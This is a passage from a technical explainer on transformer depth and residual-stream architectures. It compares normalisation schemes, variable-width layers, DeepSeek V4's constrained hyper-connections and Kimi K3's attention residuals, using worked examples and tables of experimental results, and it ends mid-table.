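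Whether the lower loss comes from better use of late layers is less certain. Sun, Song and colleagues deleted layers one at a time from their 130-million-parameter model, and losing a late layer did more damage if the model used LayerNorm Scaling. But three other tests in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* showed no greater use of late layers than in ordinary pre-norm models, and the computation moved towards earlier layers.

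Muhtar and colleagues found that some common features of current models also slow the growth of the residual stream. These include mixture-of-experts (MoE) sublayers, longer training texts, and attention heads that share keys and values. Combining several such features raised the average test accuracy of a 32-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters by 4.6 points. Fahim and Karim trained only dense models, so a 64-layer MoE model might lose less from its extra depth.

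### From 48 to 512 layers

Srivastava and Kanan tested a much more extreme range of depths. They fixed the width at 128 and trained models with 48, 96, 192, 256, 384 and 512 layers, so the number of parameters rose from 18 million to 111 million. In the main experiment, all methods used the same peak learning rate.

Post-norm models diverged from 192 layers on, with their loss growing out of control. Models with LayerNorm Scaling or normalisation on both sides got worse beyond 96 layers. Pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512.

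The researchers then tuned the learning rate for every method at every depth. With tuning, post-norm trained up to 256 layers, but it still got much worse at 384 and diverged at 512 at every rate they tried. Its failure at 192 layers was therefore partly due to the shared learning rate. LayerNorm Scaling and normalisation on both sides still degraded beyond 96 layers after tuning, so a method that helps a 32-layer model can hurt a much deeper one.

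The paper's own method, LayerRoPE, had the lowest loss at every depth and was the only one whose loss kept falling almost steadily up to 512 layers. It multiplies what each layer reads and writes by learned factors that depend on the layer's number. The trained models shrink what later layers read and enlarge what they write, so the residual stream grows even faster than in ordinary pre-norm, reaching four times the final variance in a 1.3B model. This challenges the idea that the growth itself is harmful. It may be enough for each layer to adjust to the size of the stream it receives.

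These results need not conflict with the 7B comparison. Srivastava and Kanan kept the width fixed, so every extra layer added parameters, whereas Fahim and Karim kept the number of parameters roughly fixed, so their 64-layer model had to be narrower. Suppose a 32-layer model's loss includes an error of 1.0 that is inversely proportional to width and an error of 0.5 that is inversely proportional to depth, for a total of 1.5. Doubling the layers at the same width lowers the total to 1.0 + 0.25 = 1.25. Doubling them with the same number of parameters means dividing the width by √2, which raises the total to 1.41 + 0.25 = 1.66.

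The critical-depth rule is harder to reconcile with the sweep because it predicts that extra layers hurt even at a fixed width. At a width of 128, the formula sets a limit of 12 layers, yet pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 layers. The rule therefore fails for very narrow models, though the 7B result can still hold.

A language model with 512 layers and a width of 128 is not a practical design, so the sweep mainly tests which methods keep training stable. The best balance of depth and width also depends on how layers read the residual stream. Attention residuals, which let layers draw selectively on earlier outputs, shift that balance towards more layers.

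### Narrowing the layers at three quarters of the depth

In all these comparisons, every layer of a model has the same width. *Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) varies the width from layer to layer while keeping the number of layers and parameters fixed. Its narrow layers read and write only some of the stream's entries. The other entries pass by unchanged, and wider layers further up can read them again.

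Researchers compared a uniform model of 500 million parameters and 24 layers with four other shapes, whose layers became steadily wider, became steadily narrower, were widest in the middle or were narrowest in the middle. The narrow middle was consistently best, although the researchers had first expected a wide middle to win because earlier work associated the middle layers with processing meaning. After further tests at three sizes, they put the narrowest layer 75 percent of the way up the stack and gave it 30 percent of the uniform model's width. If the uniform model has 40 layers of width 1,600, the narrowest layer is layer 30, with a width of 480.

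Their figure of 22 percent fewer operations comes from fitted curves of loss against training compute. The uniform model with 2 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.751, and according to the curves, a variable-width model would need only 77.8 percent of the compute to match it. At equal parameter counts, the variable-width models used only 2.5 to 4.6 percent fewer operations, but their loss was also 0.016 to 0.039 nats lower. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a uniform model would need considerably more compute to achieve even that small an improvement.

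The cache of keys and values also shrinks by 10 to 11 percent. Its size depends on the sum of the layers' widths, while the number of parameters depends on the sum of their squares. For example, two layers of widths 1 and 7 have as many parameters as two layers of width 5, because 1 + 49 = 25 + 25, but their widths add up to 8 instead of 10.

The results suggest that layers near the bottom and top of the stack need the most capacity, and those around three quarters of the way up need the least. This pattern fits the pruning experiments, in which many models could spare late layers but not the last one. A layer with 30 percent of the width has about 9 percent of the weights. The narrow layers may still be useful, since the researchers got the best results at 30 percent of the width and did not remove the layers. Earlier researchers who varied only the feed-forward sublayers got better results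 by making the middle ones larger, so the best distribution may depend on which part of a layer changes size.

A uniform 64-layer model may perform worse than a 32-layer one partly because it gives layers that need little width as many parameters as layers that need a lot. Wu and colleagues compared models with the same number of layers, and none had more than 40, so their experiments do not show whether extra depth would help if the added layers were narrow.

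## DeepSeek V4: four residual streams instead of one

Changing a model's shape or normalisation affects how strongly each layer reads the residual stream, but the layer still receives a single sum of everything below it. DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, instead keeps four parallel streams for every token. The larger version, V4 Pro, has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, so its four streams hold 28,672 numbers per token. Each sublayer still reads and writes a single vector of 7,168 numbers. The model can carry more information between layers without making them wider, which may help if the stream's width is a bottleneck, as Csordás and colleagues suspected.

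### Reading, writing and mixing

The design comes from *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance, 2024), which replaced the plain addition with three sets of learned weights. Read weights combine the streams into the single vector that a sublayer processes. Write weights set how much of the sublayer's output goes to each stream. Mixing weights form a small square matrix that sets how much of each old stream goes into each new one.

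With two streams, h1 and h2, a sublayer computes

output = F(r1·h1 + r2·h2)

new h1 = m11·h1 + m12·h2 + w1·output

new h2 = m21·h1 + m22·h2 + w2·output

where F is Norm followed by attention or the feed-forward network. For any number of streams, stacked as the rows of a matrix H, this becomes

H(l+1) = M·H(l) + w·F(r·H(l))

With one stream, r, w and M are single numbers. If all three are 1, the equation reduces to h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)), the ordinary pre-norm sum.

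At the start of training, the model behaves like an ordinary one with a single stream. Every stream begins as a copy of the embedding, the mixing matrix leaves each stream unchanged, and each sublayer reads one stream and writes equally to all of them, so all the streams hold the same sum. They diverge as training changes the weights for mixing, reading and writing. Each sublayer computes part of these weights from the current streams, so the weights also vary by token. After the last layer, the model adds the streams together to make its prediction.

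Several streams let a layer favour some earlier outputs over others. Without mixing between streams, a later sublayer receives an earlier one's output at a strength equal to the dot product of the earlier sublayer's write weights and the later one's read weights. Suppose a sublayer writes to four streams with weights 1.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A later sublayer with read weights 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 receives the output at a strength of 1.48, while one with read weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 receives it at 0.28. In a single plain stream, the strength is always 1. *Depth Memory* (2026) compares the read weights to an attention query and the write weights to a key, and treats the streams as a memory of earlier layers.

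Separate streams can also reduce dilution. After 122 equally long, unrelated updates to one stream, the next update is about 9 percent as long as the stream. If the model spread the same updates evenly over four streams, each would hold about 30 of them, and the next update would be about 18 percent as long as its stream. The gain disappears if later layers read all four streams equally.

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on models with about 1 billion parameters. The ordinary model had a loss of 2.811. Four streams lowered it to 2.781, and eight lowered it only slightly further, to 2.778. One stream with trainable weights did slightly worse than the ordinary model, at 2.819, which makes sense because every later layer still receives the same total. In a model with 7 billion parameters, four streams lowered the loss by 0.022. The inputs to neighbouring layers also became less similar, which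 they took as a sign that each layer has more impact. But layers that read from different streams will have less similar inputs whatever they compute, so the loss is better evidence.

### Small gains multiply

The mixing matrices could make the signal grow or shrink too much, because what a low layer writes is multiplied by the matrix of every sublayer above it. If mixing enlarged the streams by 5 percent per layer, they would grow by a factor of 1.05⁶¹, or about 20, over 61 layers. V4 Pro mixes at each sublayer, so a 5 percent gain at each of its 122 steps would enlarge them by a factor of about 385. A loss of 5 percent per layer would leave only about 4 percent of the original signal after 61 layers.

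Backpropagation multiplies gradients by the same matrices, so the product of those matrices replaces the factor of 1 that made deep residual networks trainable. Gradients can therefore shrink toward zero as depth grows, as in He and colleagues' network with a halved identity path.

DeepSeek researchers Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in a 27B model with 30 layers in *mHC*. They multiplied the sublayers' mixing matrices together and found combined gains that peaked near 3,000. An average increase of 14 percent per sublayer is enough to produce that over 60 sublayers. At the same rate, 120 sublayers would give a gain of about 9 million. The training loss also jumped around step 12,000 of 50,000.

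### Rows and columns that sum to 1

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) keep the mixing but require the matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1.

Because the rows sum to 1, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones and cannot be longer than the longest of them. The columns also sum to 1, so mixing does not change the sum of the streams. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both properties hold across any number of layers.

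Training produces arbitrary numbers, so the model has to turn them into such a matrix. It first applies the exponential function, which makes every entry positive. The Sinkhorn-Knopp method then divides each column by its sum, divides each row by its sum, and repeats. Here is an example that starts from the positive matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1).

| Step | First row | Second row | Column sums |
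|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 2 |
| Divide the columns by their sums | 0.800, 0.500 | 0.200, 0.500 | 1, 1 |
| Divide the rows by their sums | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.286, 0.714 | 0.901, 1.099 |
| Repeat both steps | 0.661, 0.339 | 0.328, 0.672 | 0.989, 1.011 |
| Limit | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 | 1, 1 |

Suppose an entry is 6 in the first stream and 3 in the second. The starting matrix would turn these values into 27 and 9. The final matrix turns 6 and 3 into 5 and 4, which still add up to 9.

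Mixing again with the same matrix gives 4.67 and 4.33. Averaging keeps the total the same but shrinks the difference between the streams, here from 3 to 1 to 0.33. Even if two streams exchanged only 1 percent of their content at each step, about 8 percent of an initial difference would remain after 122 steps. A deep model that needs distinct streams must therefore mix them very little or keep writing new differences into them.

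DeepSeek runs 20 rounds of the normalisation, which gives an approximate result. Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan (2026) point out in *go-mHC* that the error accumulates with depth, and they propose an exact construction, which they tested in a 30-million-parameter model. In the 27B model, Xie and colleagues found that the largest combined gain was about 1.6, compared with nearly 3,000 for free mixing. They also kept the read weights between 0 and 1 and the write weights between 0 and 2, so that positive and negative weights cannot cancel a signal.

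### Gains at 27 billion parameters

The mHC experiments used MoE models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters and 12, 18 and 30 layers, respectively. At the largest size, mHC's final loss was 0.021 nats lower than the ordinary model's. The advantage shrank only slightly from the smallest model to the largest. The table gives the 27B models' scores on five of the eight tests.

| Test | One stream | Four streams, free mixing | Four streams, mHC |
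|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| GSM8K | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| HellaSwag | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| TriviaQA | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from having four streams, since the model with free mixing trains unstably but still scores almost as well as the constrained one. The constraint mainly makes the design safer to scale up.

The extra streams add little arithmetic. A sublayer with four streams needs 24 weights per token: 4 for reading, 4 for writing and 16 for mixing. In V4 Pro, the matrices that compute these weights have about 84 million parameters in total, or 0.005 percent of the model.

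Moving the streams in and out of memory adds more overhead. For each dimension of the model's width, a simple implementation reads 21 numbers per sublayer, compared with 2 for an ordinary residual connection. DeepSeek merged several of these operations and recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them, which reduced the extra training time to 6.7 percent.

### V4 and its followers

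V4 Pro and the 43-layer V4 Flash both use four streams and 20 rounds of normalisation. They score higher than DeepSeek's previous model on most tests, but DeepSeek also changed the attention design, the training data and the optimiser (the method that updates the weights), so the scores can't be used to isolate mHC's contribution. The controlled comparisons in the mHC paper go up to only 30 layers, half the depth of V4 Pro.

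Even with constrained mixing, the loss still spiked during training, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, and the spikes always coincided with extreme values in the expert layers. DeepSeek limited the size of these values and, after a spike, temporarily used a slightly older copy of the weights to choose each token's experts.

Other developers soon adopted parallel streams. Raschka lists four-stream mHC in Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, a 45-layer model from August 2026, and in Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash, a 43-layer model from November. Tencent's Hy4 uses a simpler form called identity hyper-connections, which has four streams with learned reading and writing but no mixing. Each stream is therefore still a plain sum, but with different weights on the updates.

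### What the four streams do in V4 Flash

Every sublayer can use all four streams, but whether it does depends on training. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the weights at all 86 sublayers of V4 Flash on 512 passages of web text. They calculated the effective number of streams in use by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weight shares. For example, shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.9 streams, and equal shares give 4.

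By this count, a sublayer reads from 2.0 streams and writes to 1.8 on average. Streams 0 and 1 are the main source for 32 of the 44 sublayers in layers 0 to 21, and streams 2 and 3 are the main source for 36 of the 42 sublayers in later layers. The streams stay distinct, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 after the first layer.

The streams mix weakly, and mostly in the earlier layers. In layers 0 to 21, each new stream takes on average about 9 percent of its weight from the other streams at each sublayer. In layers 22 to 42 the share falls to about 2 percent, so the mixing matrices nearly equal the identity matrix, which would leave every stream unchanged. Zhao and colleagues cannot tell whether the upper layers benefit little from exchanging information between streams or whether the Sinkhorn-Knopp step weakens the gradients that would increase the exchange.

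The team then altered the weights of the trained model and measured how much worse it performed. When they kept only the two or three largest weights, they rescaled them to preserve the total. The last column is the average over six tests, and the dash marks a change for which the study gives no test score.

| Change | Perplexity | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | 84.2 |
| Keep the three largest read weights | 11.42 | 83.8 |
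| Keep the three largest write weights | 11.46 | 84.2 |
| Keep the two largest read weights | 12.51 | 81.3 |
| Keep the two largest write weights | 12.72 | 77.6 |
| Remove mixing in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 84.3 |
| Remove mixing in layers 0–21 | 15.78 | – |
| Remove mixing in all layers | 15.88 | 80.9 |
| Use the average mixing matrices in layers 0–21 | 11.18 | 84.0 |

Each sublayer can do without one stream, but the least-used stream differs from sublayer to sublayer, so the model needs all four. Limiting the write weights to two streams cut the GSM8K score from 95.8 to 58.2, even though an effective count of 1.8 might suggest that two are enough, so small weights can matter, just as small updates can.

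This trained model depends on early mixing, but the mixing hardly needs to vary from token to token, since fixed average matrices work almost as well. These edits do not show that a model needs early mixing to learn well. The upper layers of V4 Flash received mixed streams throughout training, so removing the mixing afterwards gives them input unlike what they were trained on.

Smaller models can use their streams differently. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of models with 120 and 360 million parameters whose streams could mix freely. In these models, the layers did most of their reading and writing in one stream, which also held most of the interpretable features.

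### Interpretability tools that assume one stream

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most methods for studying a model's internals assume a single residual stream. The logit lens, for instance, decodes a single vector. Adding the four streams gives such a vector, but the next sublayer reads its own weighted combination of the streams, so the sum can contain information that this sublayer barely receives.

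With several streams, the "virtual weights" that Elhage and colleagues use to link an early and a late component must also be multiplied by a correction factor. This factor depends on the write weights, every mixing matrix in between and the read weights, all of which can change from token to token.

Ablation also becomes ambiguous, because skipping a sublayer could mean removing only its output or removing its mixing of the streams too. Removing a stream changes the mixing weights that later sublayers compute from the streams, so Peng and colleagues recorded the mixing matrices in a normal run and kept them fixed during their experiments.

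They trained a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters. At a given layer, they set two streams to zero and measured how far the output probabilities moved from their normal values. They then restored one of the two streams and calculated the share of that change it reversed, averaged over the layers.

For streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 repaired 81 percent of the damage and restoring stream 2 repaired 75 percent. The researchers consider these two streams redundant. Streams 1 and 3 arrange texts in a fairly similar way, as measured by CKA, but they aren't interchangeable, since restoring stream 3 repaired 82 percent of the damage and restoring stream 1 repaired only 67 percent.

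The case for a special redundancy between streams 0 and 2 is weaker than these figures make it look. If two streams made separate contributions that added up, their repair rates would sum to about 100 percent. The sum is 155 percent for streams 0 and 2, but it is at least 137 percent for every other pair, so all the streams seem to overlap. The model is also weak, passing a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so the experiment is more useful as a method than as a description of V4.

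### Four streams without mixing

*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained models from scratch with different parts of the design removed, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. The table shows the results for a 24-layer MoE model with 15 billion parameters. With "fixed" weights, the model reads the plain average of the streams and writes equally to all of them.

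| Read and write weights | Mixing | Loss | Average score on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary stream | – | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Learned | mHC | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned | None | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Learned | Free | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Fixed | mHC | 1.678 | 52.5 |
| Fixed | Free | 1.660 | 56.0 |

Learning the weights for reading from and writing to the streams gives nearly the whole gain without any mixing between streams. Unconstrained mixing can also give nearly the whole gain when the read and write weights are fixed, but constrained mixing alone gives none.

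The four streams behave like one if every sublayer reads only their average and writes its output equally to all of them. Doubly stochastic mixing leaves the average unchanged, and writing the output equally to all streams adds it to the average once. The average therefore follows the ordinary residual equation h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)).

This also resolves an apparent conflict with DeepSeek's work. Xie and colleagues found that mixing accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 nats that hyper-connections gained, but they measured this with unconstrained mixing, and the constraint that makes mixing safe also removes most of its benefit.

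Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the mixing and cut the memory traffic. Their version, SimpleHC, computes the read and write weights for four consecutive sublayers (two layers) at once, from the streams at the start of the group. At a width of 6,144, it added 2.4 percent to training time, compared with about 7 percent for mHC. In a 32-layer model with 30 billion parameters, SimpleHC, mHC and the version without mixing all reached a loss of 1.561, compared with 1.579 for one stream. Their average scores on 14 tests were between 62.8 and 63.1, compared with 59.3 for one stream.

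To test stability, the team also trained 64-layer models with 230 billion parameters at ten times the usual learning rate. The size of the gradients spiked to about 1.9 million in the mHC model but stayed bounded in the two versions without mixing. Because the learning rate was so high, the test does not show that mHC is unstable in ordinary training. But the constraint on mixing only limits how much the matrices can amplify the streams, and instability can start elsewhere in the model.

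SimpleHC normally passes each sublayer's output to the later sublayers in its group. To test how much neighbouring sublayers depend on one another, the researchers tried another variant that withheld the outputs until the end of the group. The four sublayers in each group then worked in parallel, so the 24-layer model had only 12 sequential steps. The loss rose from 1.660 to 1.705, above the ordinary model's 1.678. The increase is two and a half times the gain from the extra streams, so passing on each output immediately matters more in this model than the number of streams.

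## Kimi K3: layers that choose which earlier layers to read

Hyper-connections let a sublayer favour some streams over others, but each stream is still a running sum, so individual outputs are hard to separate. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, keeps groups of earlier outputs separate and lets each sublayer set how much of each group to read. *Attention Residuals*, published in March 2026 by Moonshot's research group, the Kimi Team, introduced this method.

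### A softmax over earlier outputs

In an ordinary pre-norm model, each sublayer reads the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs, and every term in that sum has a weight of 1. Call the embedding v0 and the outputs of the sublayers below v1, v2 and so on. With attention residuals, sublayer l reads a weighted average:

h(l) = α0·v0 + α1·v1 + … + α(l−1)·v(l−1)

αi = exp(q(l) · RMSNorm(vi)) / [sum of exp(q(l) · RMSNorm(vj)) over all earlier outputs j]

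Here q(l) is a query vector learned for sublayer l during training. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which puts all the outputs on the same scale before the comparison. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Attention usually applies softmax across positions in the text, but here it runs over earlier outputs at a single position.

The next table shows this calculation for the attention sublayer of the second layer, which has three vectors to choose from. The width is 2, and the query is (0.5, 1).

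| Source | Vector | After RMSNorm | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.665 |
| First attention sublayer | (2, −2) | (1, −1) | −0.5 | 0.090 |
| First feed-forward sublayer | (−4, 4) | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.245 |

The sublayer reads 0.665 × (1, 1) + 0.090 × (2, −2) + 0.245 × (−4, 4), which is about (−0.13, 1.46). The plain sum would be (−1, 3). Without RMSNorm, the feed-forward output would have the highest score and a weight of 0.60, mainly because it is the longest vector.

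The query is the same for every text, but the outputs differ from token to token, so the weights do too. All queries start at zero, which gives every source the same weight, so each sublayer initially reads the average of all earlier outputs. Norm rescales each sublayer's input, so an average has the same effect as a sum, and the model starts out equivalent to an ordinary pre-norm one.

Gradients still have a direct path to earlier layers, but the path is now weighted. Jonathan Su shows in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* that each read passes the gradient back to source i multiplied by αi, plus a second term for how changing the source changes the weights. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every sublayer keeps some direct connection to every earlier one.

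### Blocks of twelve layers

The full version of the method has to keep every output until the last sublayer has run, because any later sublayer might read it. In K3 that would mean 187 vectors per token, one for the embedding and one for each of the 186 sublayers. Small training runs need no extra memory for this, since they already store the outputs to compute gradients. Large runs would need more, because they normally discard many of the outputs and recompute them later. They also spread the layers over many chips, so each group of chips would have to pass a growing list of outputs to the next. *Depth Memory* lists extra memory during inference as a further drawback.

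The block version adds up the outputs within each block of consecutive layers, as an ordinary residual stream does, and stores only the total. Each sublayer chooses among the embedding, the totals of the completed blocks, and the running sum of its own block.

According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, K3's configuration file sets the block size to 12. That splits the 93 layers into seven blocks of 12 and one of 9, matching the eight blocks Su reports. The attention sublayer of layer 40, for example, can read from five vectors: the embedding, the totals of layers 1–12, 13–24 and 25–36, and the running sum of layers 37–39. No sublayer can read from more than nine. Layer 40 cannot read more from layer 30 than from layer 31, because both are part of the same total.

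Storing fewer vectors per token saves a lot of memory when a model reads a long prompt. The Kimi Team calculates that eight vectors per token take 15 GB for a prompt of 128K tokens, which matches K3's width of 7,168 at two bytes per number. Storing 187 vectors per token would take about 350 GB. Splitting the prompt over several chips reduces the 15 GB to 1.9 GB per chip, and also reading it in pieces of 16K tokens reduces that to under 0.3 GB.

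Because the queries do not depend on the text, the model can score the completed blocks for all the sublayers of a new block at once, before any of them runs, which saves repeated reads from memory. The Kimi Team estimates that each sublayer moves 5.5 numbers to or from memory per dimension of the width, compared with 3 for an ordinary stream and 34 for mHC with four streams. The team measured less than 4 percent extra training time and less than 2 percent extra delay during text generation. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* gives about the same figures for both.

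### Loss at five sizes

To test the method, the Kimi Team trained mixture-of-experts models of five sizes. They trained all versions of a given size with the settings chosen for the ordinary model, which if anything favours it. The table gives the loss in nats.

| Active parameters | Layers | Ordinary stream | Block version | Full version | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 194M | 12 | 1.931 | 1.909 | 1.899 | 1.906 |
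| 241M | 13 | 1.895 | 1.875 | 1.874 | 1.869 |
| 296M | 14 | 1.829 | 1.809 | 1.804 | 1.807 |
| 436M | 16 | 1.766 | 1.746 | 1.737 | 1.747 |
| 528M | 17 | 1.719 | 1.693 | 1.692 | 1.694 |

The block version lowers the loss by 0.020 to 0.026 nats at every size. The gaps between the full and block versions in the table are 0.010, 0.001, 0.005, 0.009 and 0.001, which show no steady trend, although the Kimi Team says the gap narrows as models grow.

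Attention residuals and mHC are nearly tied. mHC beats the block version of attention residuals by 0.002 to 0.006 at the three smallest sizes and trails it by 0.001 at the two largest. It also beats the full version at 241M. The stronger argument for attention residuals is their lower memory traffic, although Zhang and colleagues later made hyper-connections more efficient by dropping the mixing between streams.

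The Kimi Team's best-known claim is that the block version is worth 1.25 times as much training compute. It comes from curves fitted to the losses above. At about 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations, the curves give 1.714 for the ordinary model and 1.692 for the block version, which is 1.3 percent lower. On the ordinary model's curve, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.057, so a further 1.3 percent requires

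1.013^(1/0.057) ≈ 1.25

times the compute. Because the exponent is so small, the factor is sensitive to small errors. If the gap between the curves were 0.005 nats smaller or larger, the factor would be about 1.19 or 1.32.

SemiAnalysis quotes Moonshot as saying that attention residuals made K3's training about 25 percent more efficient. That is the same figure as in the sweep, and K3 has about 200 times as many active parameters as the sweep's largest model. Moonshot also reports that K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, but that figure covers all the changes to the architecture, data and training.

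### A 48-billion-parameter model

The largest direct comparison in *Attention Residuals* uses two models, each with 27 layers and 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One has an ordinary residual stream, and the other groups its layers into nine blocks of three. Both trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. The table gives eight of the 15 test scores.

| Test | What it covers | Ordinary stream | Attention residuals |
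|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 36.9 | 44.4 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| TriviaQA | Facts | 69.9 | 71.8 |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 81.7 | 82.4 |
| HellaSwag | Sentence endings | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder broad knowledge | 52.2 | 52.2 |

No score fell, and the median gain over all 15 tests was 1.2 points. The Kimi Team takes the larger gains on GPQA Diamond, MATH and HumanEval as a sign that the method helps most with tasks in which later layers build on earlier results. The evidence for this is weak, because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so its 7.5-point gain is about 15 questions, and GSM8K, which also requires several steps, improved less than the fact questions in TriviaQA.

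In the ordinary model, updates keep getting larger with depth, which lets later layers still influence the growing stream. In the other model, updates grow within a block and shrink again at the start of the next one. This limits dilution, because a block total in K3 contains at most 24 updates, whereas a plain stream would contain 185 when the last sublayer writes to it.

Gradients in the ordinary model were much larger in the earliest layers than elsewhere, and attention residuals spread them more evenly. The large early gradients agree with the healthy early gradients that Li and colleagues measured in a pre-norm model, and contradict Fahim and Karim's finding that the first layers receive too weak a signal.

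### Where the gain comes from

The Kimi Team then varied the method in the 16-layer model with 436 million active parameters.

| What each sublayer reads | Loss |
|---|---|
| Plain sum of everything below | 1.766 |
| Weighted sum with one learned weight per source (DenseFormer, an earlier method) | 1.767 |
| Embedding and the last eight outputs, chosen by softmax | 1.764 |
| Embedding and the running sum of everything else, chosen by softmax | 1.757 |
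| All earlier outputs, with weights that are the same for every token | 1.749 |
| Totals of two-layer blocks, chosen by softmax | 1.746 |
| All earlier outputs, chosen by softmax | 1.737 |
| The same, with a query computed from the current token | 1.731 |

Two rows suggest that much of the gain does not need a detailed choice of layers. A model that can only balance the embedding against the sum of everything else gains 0.009 nats, compared with 0.029 for the full version. Using the same weights for every token gains 0.017. That is more than half of the full gain, so DenseFormer probably did not fail only because its weights are fixed, although the Kimi Team takes its failure as evidence that the weights must depend on the input. In DeepSeek's V4 Flash, too, fixed average mixing matrices worked almost as well as ones that varied by token.

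Computing the query from the current token gives the lowest loss. The Kimi Team left it out of the standard design because it adds a large matrix to each sublayer and prevents the model from scoring the earlier blocks in advance.

In the 16-layer model, each sublayer's learned weights, averaged over many tokens, are largest for the output just before it. The embedding keeps a noticeable weight throughout the model, especially in attention sublayers. Attention sublayers spread their weight more widely than feed-forward sublayers, which concentrate on recent outputs. A few layers also give weight to much earlier outputs. In the block version, for example, layers 15 and 16 give extra weight to some early blocks.

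An output's weight is only a rough guide to its influence, because the model multiplies the weight by the original output, not the rescaled one. In the worked example, the embedding has the highest weight, 0.665, but it contributes a vector of length 0.94, which is shorter than the vector of length 1.39 that the feed-forward output contributes with a weight of 0.245.

Attention residuals also make K3 harder to study with the tools researchers use on ordinary models. No single vector in K3 contains everything the layers below have written, so replacing the state at layer 40 means replacing five vectors. Removing one layer's output also changes the weights that later sublayers give to that layer's whole block.

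### Independent tests and variants

In *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, Su confirmed the gain in a different setting, training dense 24-layer models with 0.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. Standard attention residuals lowered the loss from 2.997 to between 2.964 and 2.976, an improvement of 0.021 to 0.033 nats. Three runs of the eight-block version with different random seeds varied by only about 0.001, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The full version did worse than the 16-block version (2.972 against 2.964), whereas in the Kimi Team's experiments the full version always did best.

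Su then found a way to more than double the gain with little compute. The standard method uses the whole output as the key. Su computed the weights from only the last 128 of its 1,024 entries, while the sublayer still read the complete output. With eight blocks, the average loss fell from 2.973 to 2.944. He hypothesizes that a short key is less sensitive to details of an output that are irrelevant to whether a later layer needs it. Short keys also gave lower loss than full ones, by 0.019 nats at 1 billion parameters and 0.032 nats at 4 billion. He gives no results for an ordinary stream at those sizes.

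K3 probably has more capacity for choosing among earlier layers than it needs. Its 186 active queries each have 7,168 entries, but on average most of a query's size is in the equivalent of about 600 entries. Su also proves that 186 queries can never require more than 186 directions. Under some conditions on the rest of the network, engineers could therefore convert K3 to keys of 186 entries without changing its output. Su has not tested the conversion on K3, but it raised the losses of six of his own models by less than 0.0001.

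With a single query, a sublayer uses the same weights for every part of the stream. In another variant, Luo and colleagues split the query into several heads, each with its own softmax over the earlier outputs for its own section of the vector. This adds no parameters, and they expect it to matter more in wider models, where the most useful layers to read should differ more between sections. The Kimi Team had tried 16 heads on the block version and found a slightly higher loss, 1.752 against 1.746. That model was only 1,168 entries wide, so the result does not settle whether several heads would help at K3's width.

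*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) starts from the question of what each sublayer should store for later ones. In an ordinary residual stream, a sublayer's output equals the difference between its input and the next sublayer's input. With attention residuals, each sublayer reads a new mixture of what earlier sublayers stored, so the output and that difference are no longer the same vector, and a designer could store either.

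Normalisation also matters. In the 16-layer model, removing RMSNorm from the keys raised the full version's loss from 1.737 to 1.743. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses the block version with four layers per block, a third of K3's block size. Its RMSNorm multiplies each entry by a learned factor. This improved the model in the team's experiments, even though such factors can restore some of the differences in length that RMSNorm removes. The team was testing one component, so the result is little evidence of the size of the gain over an ordinary residual stream.

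### Does the best model become deeper?

In the *DepthBench* experiments, upper layers depended more on one another when they could choose among earlier outputs. If attention residuals make extra layers more useful in this way, the best shape for a given budget should have more layers. The Kimi Team tested this by training models in 25 shapes, with and without attention residuals, all with about 230 million active parameters and the same training compute. They varied the ratio of width to layers from 15 to 75, and the number of heads in each attention sublayer from 0.3 to 0.7 times the number of layers.

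The best ordinary model had a width-to-layers ratio of about 60 and a loss of 1.847. The best model with attention residuals had a ratio of about 45 and a loss of 1.802. If the number of parameters is proportional to layers times width squared, lowering the ratio from 60 to 45 with the same number of parameters means using 21 percent more layers and making every layer 9 percent narrower. A model with 60 layers and a width of 3,600 would become one with about 73 layers and a width of 3,270.

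The full results make this shift look less certain. The table shows the best ratio for each number of heads.

| Heads ÷ layers | Best ratio, ordinary stream | Best ratio, attention residuals |
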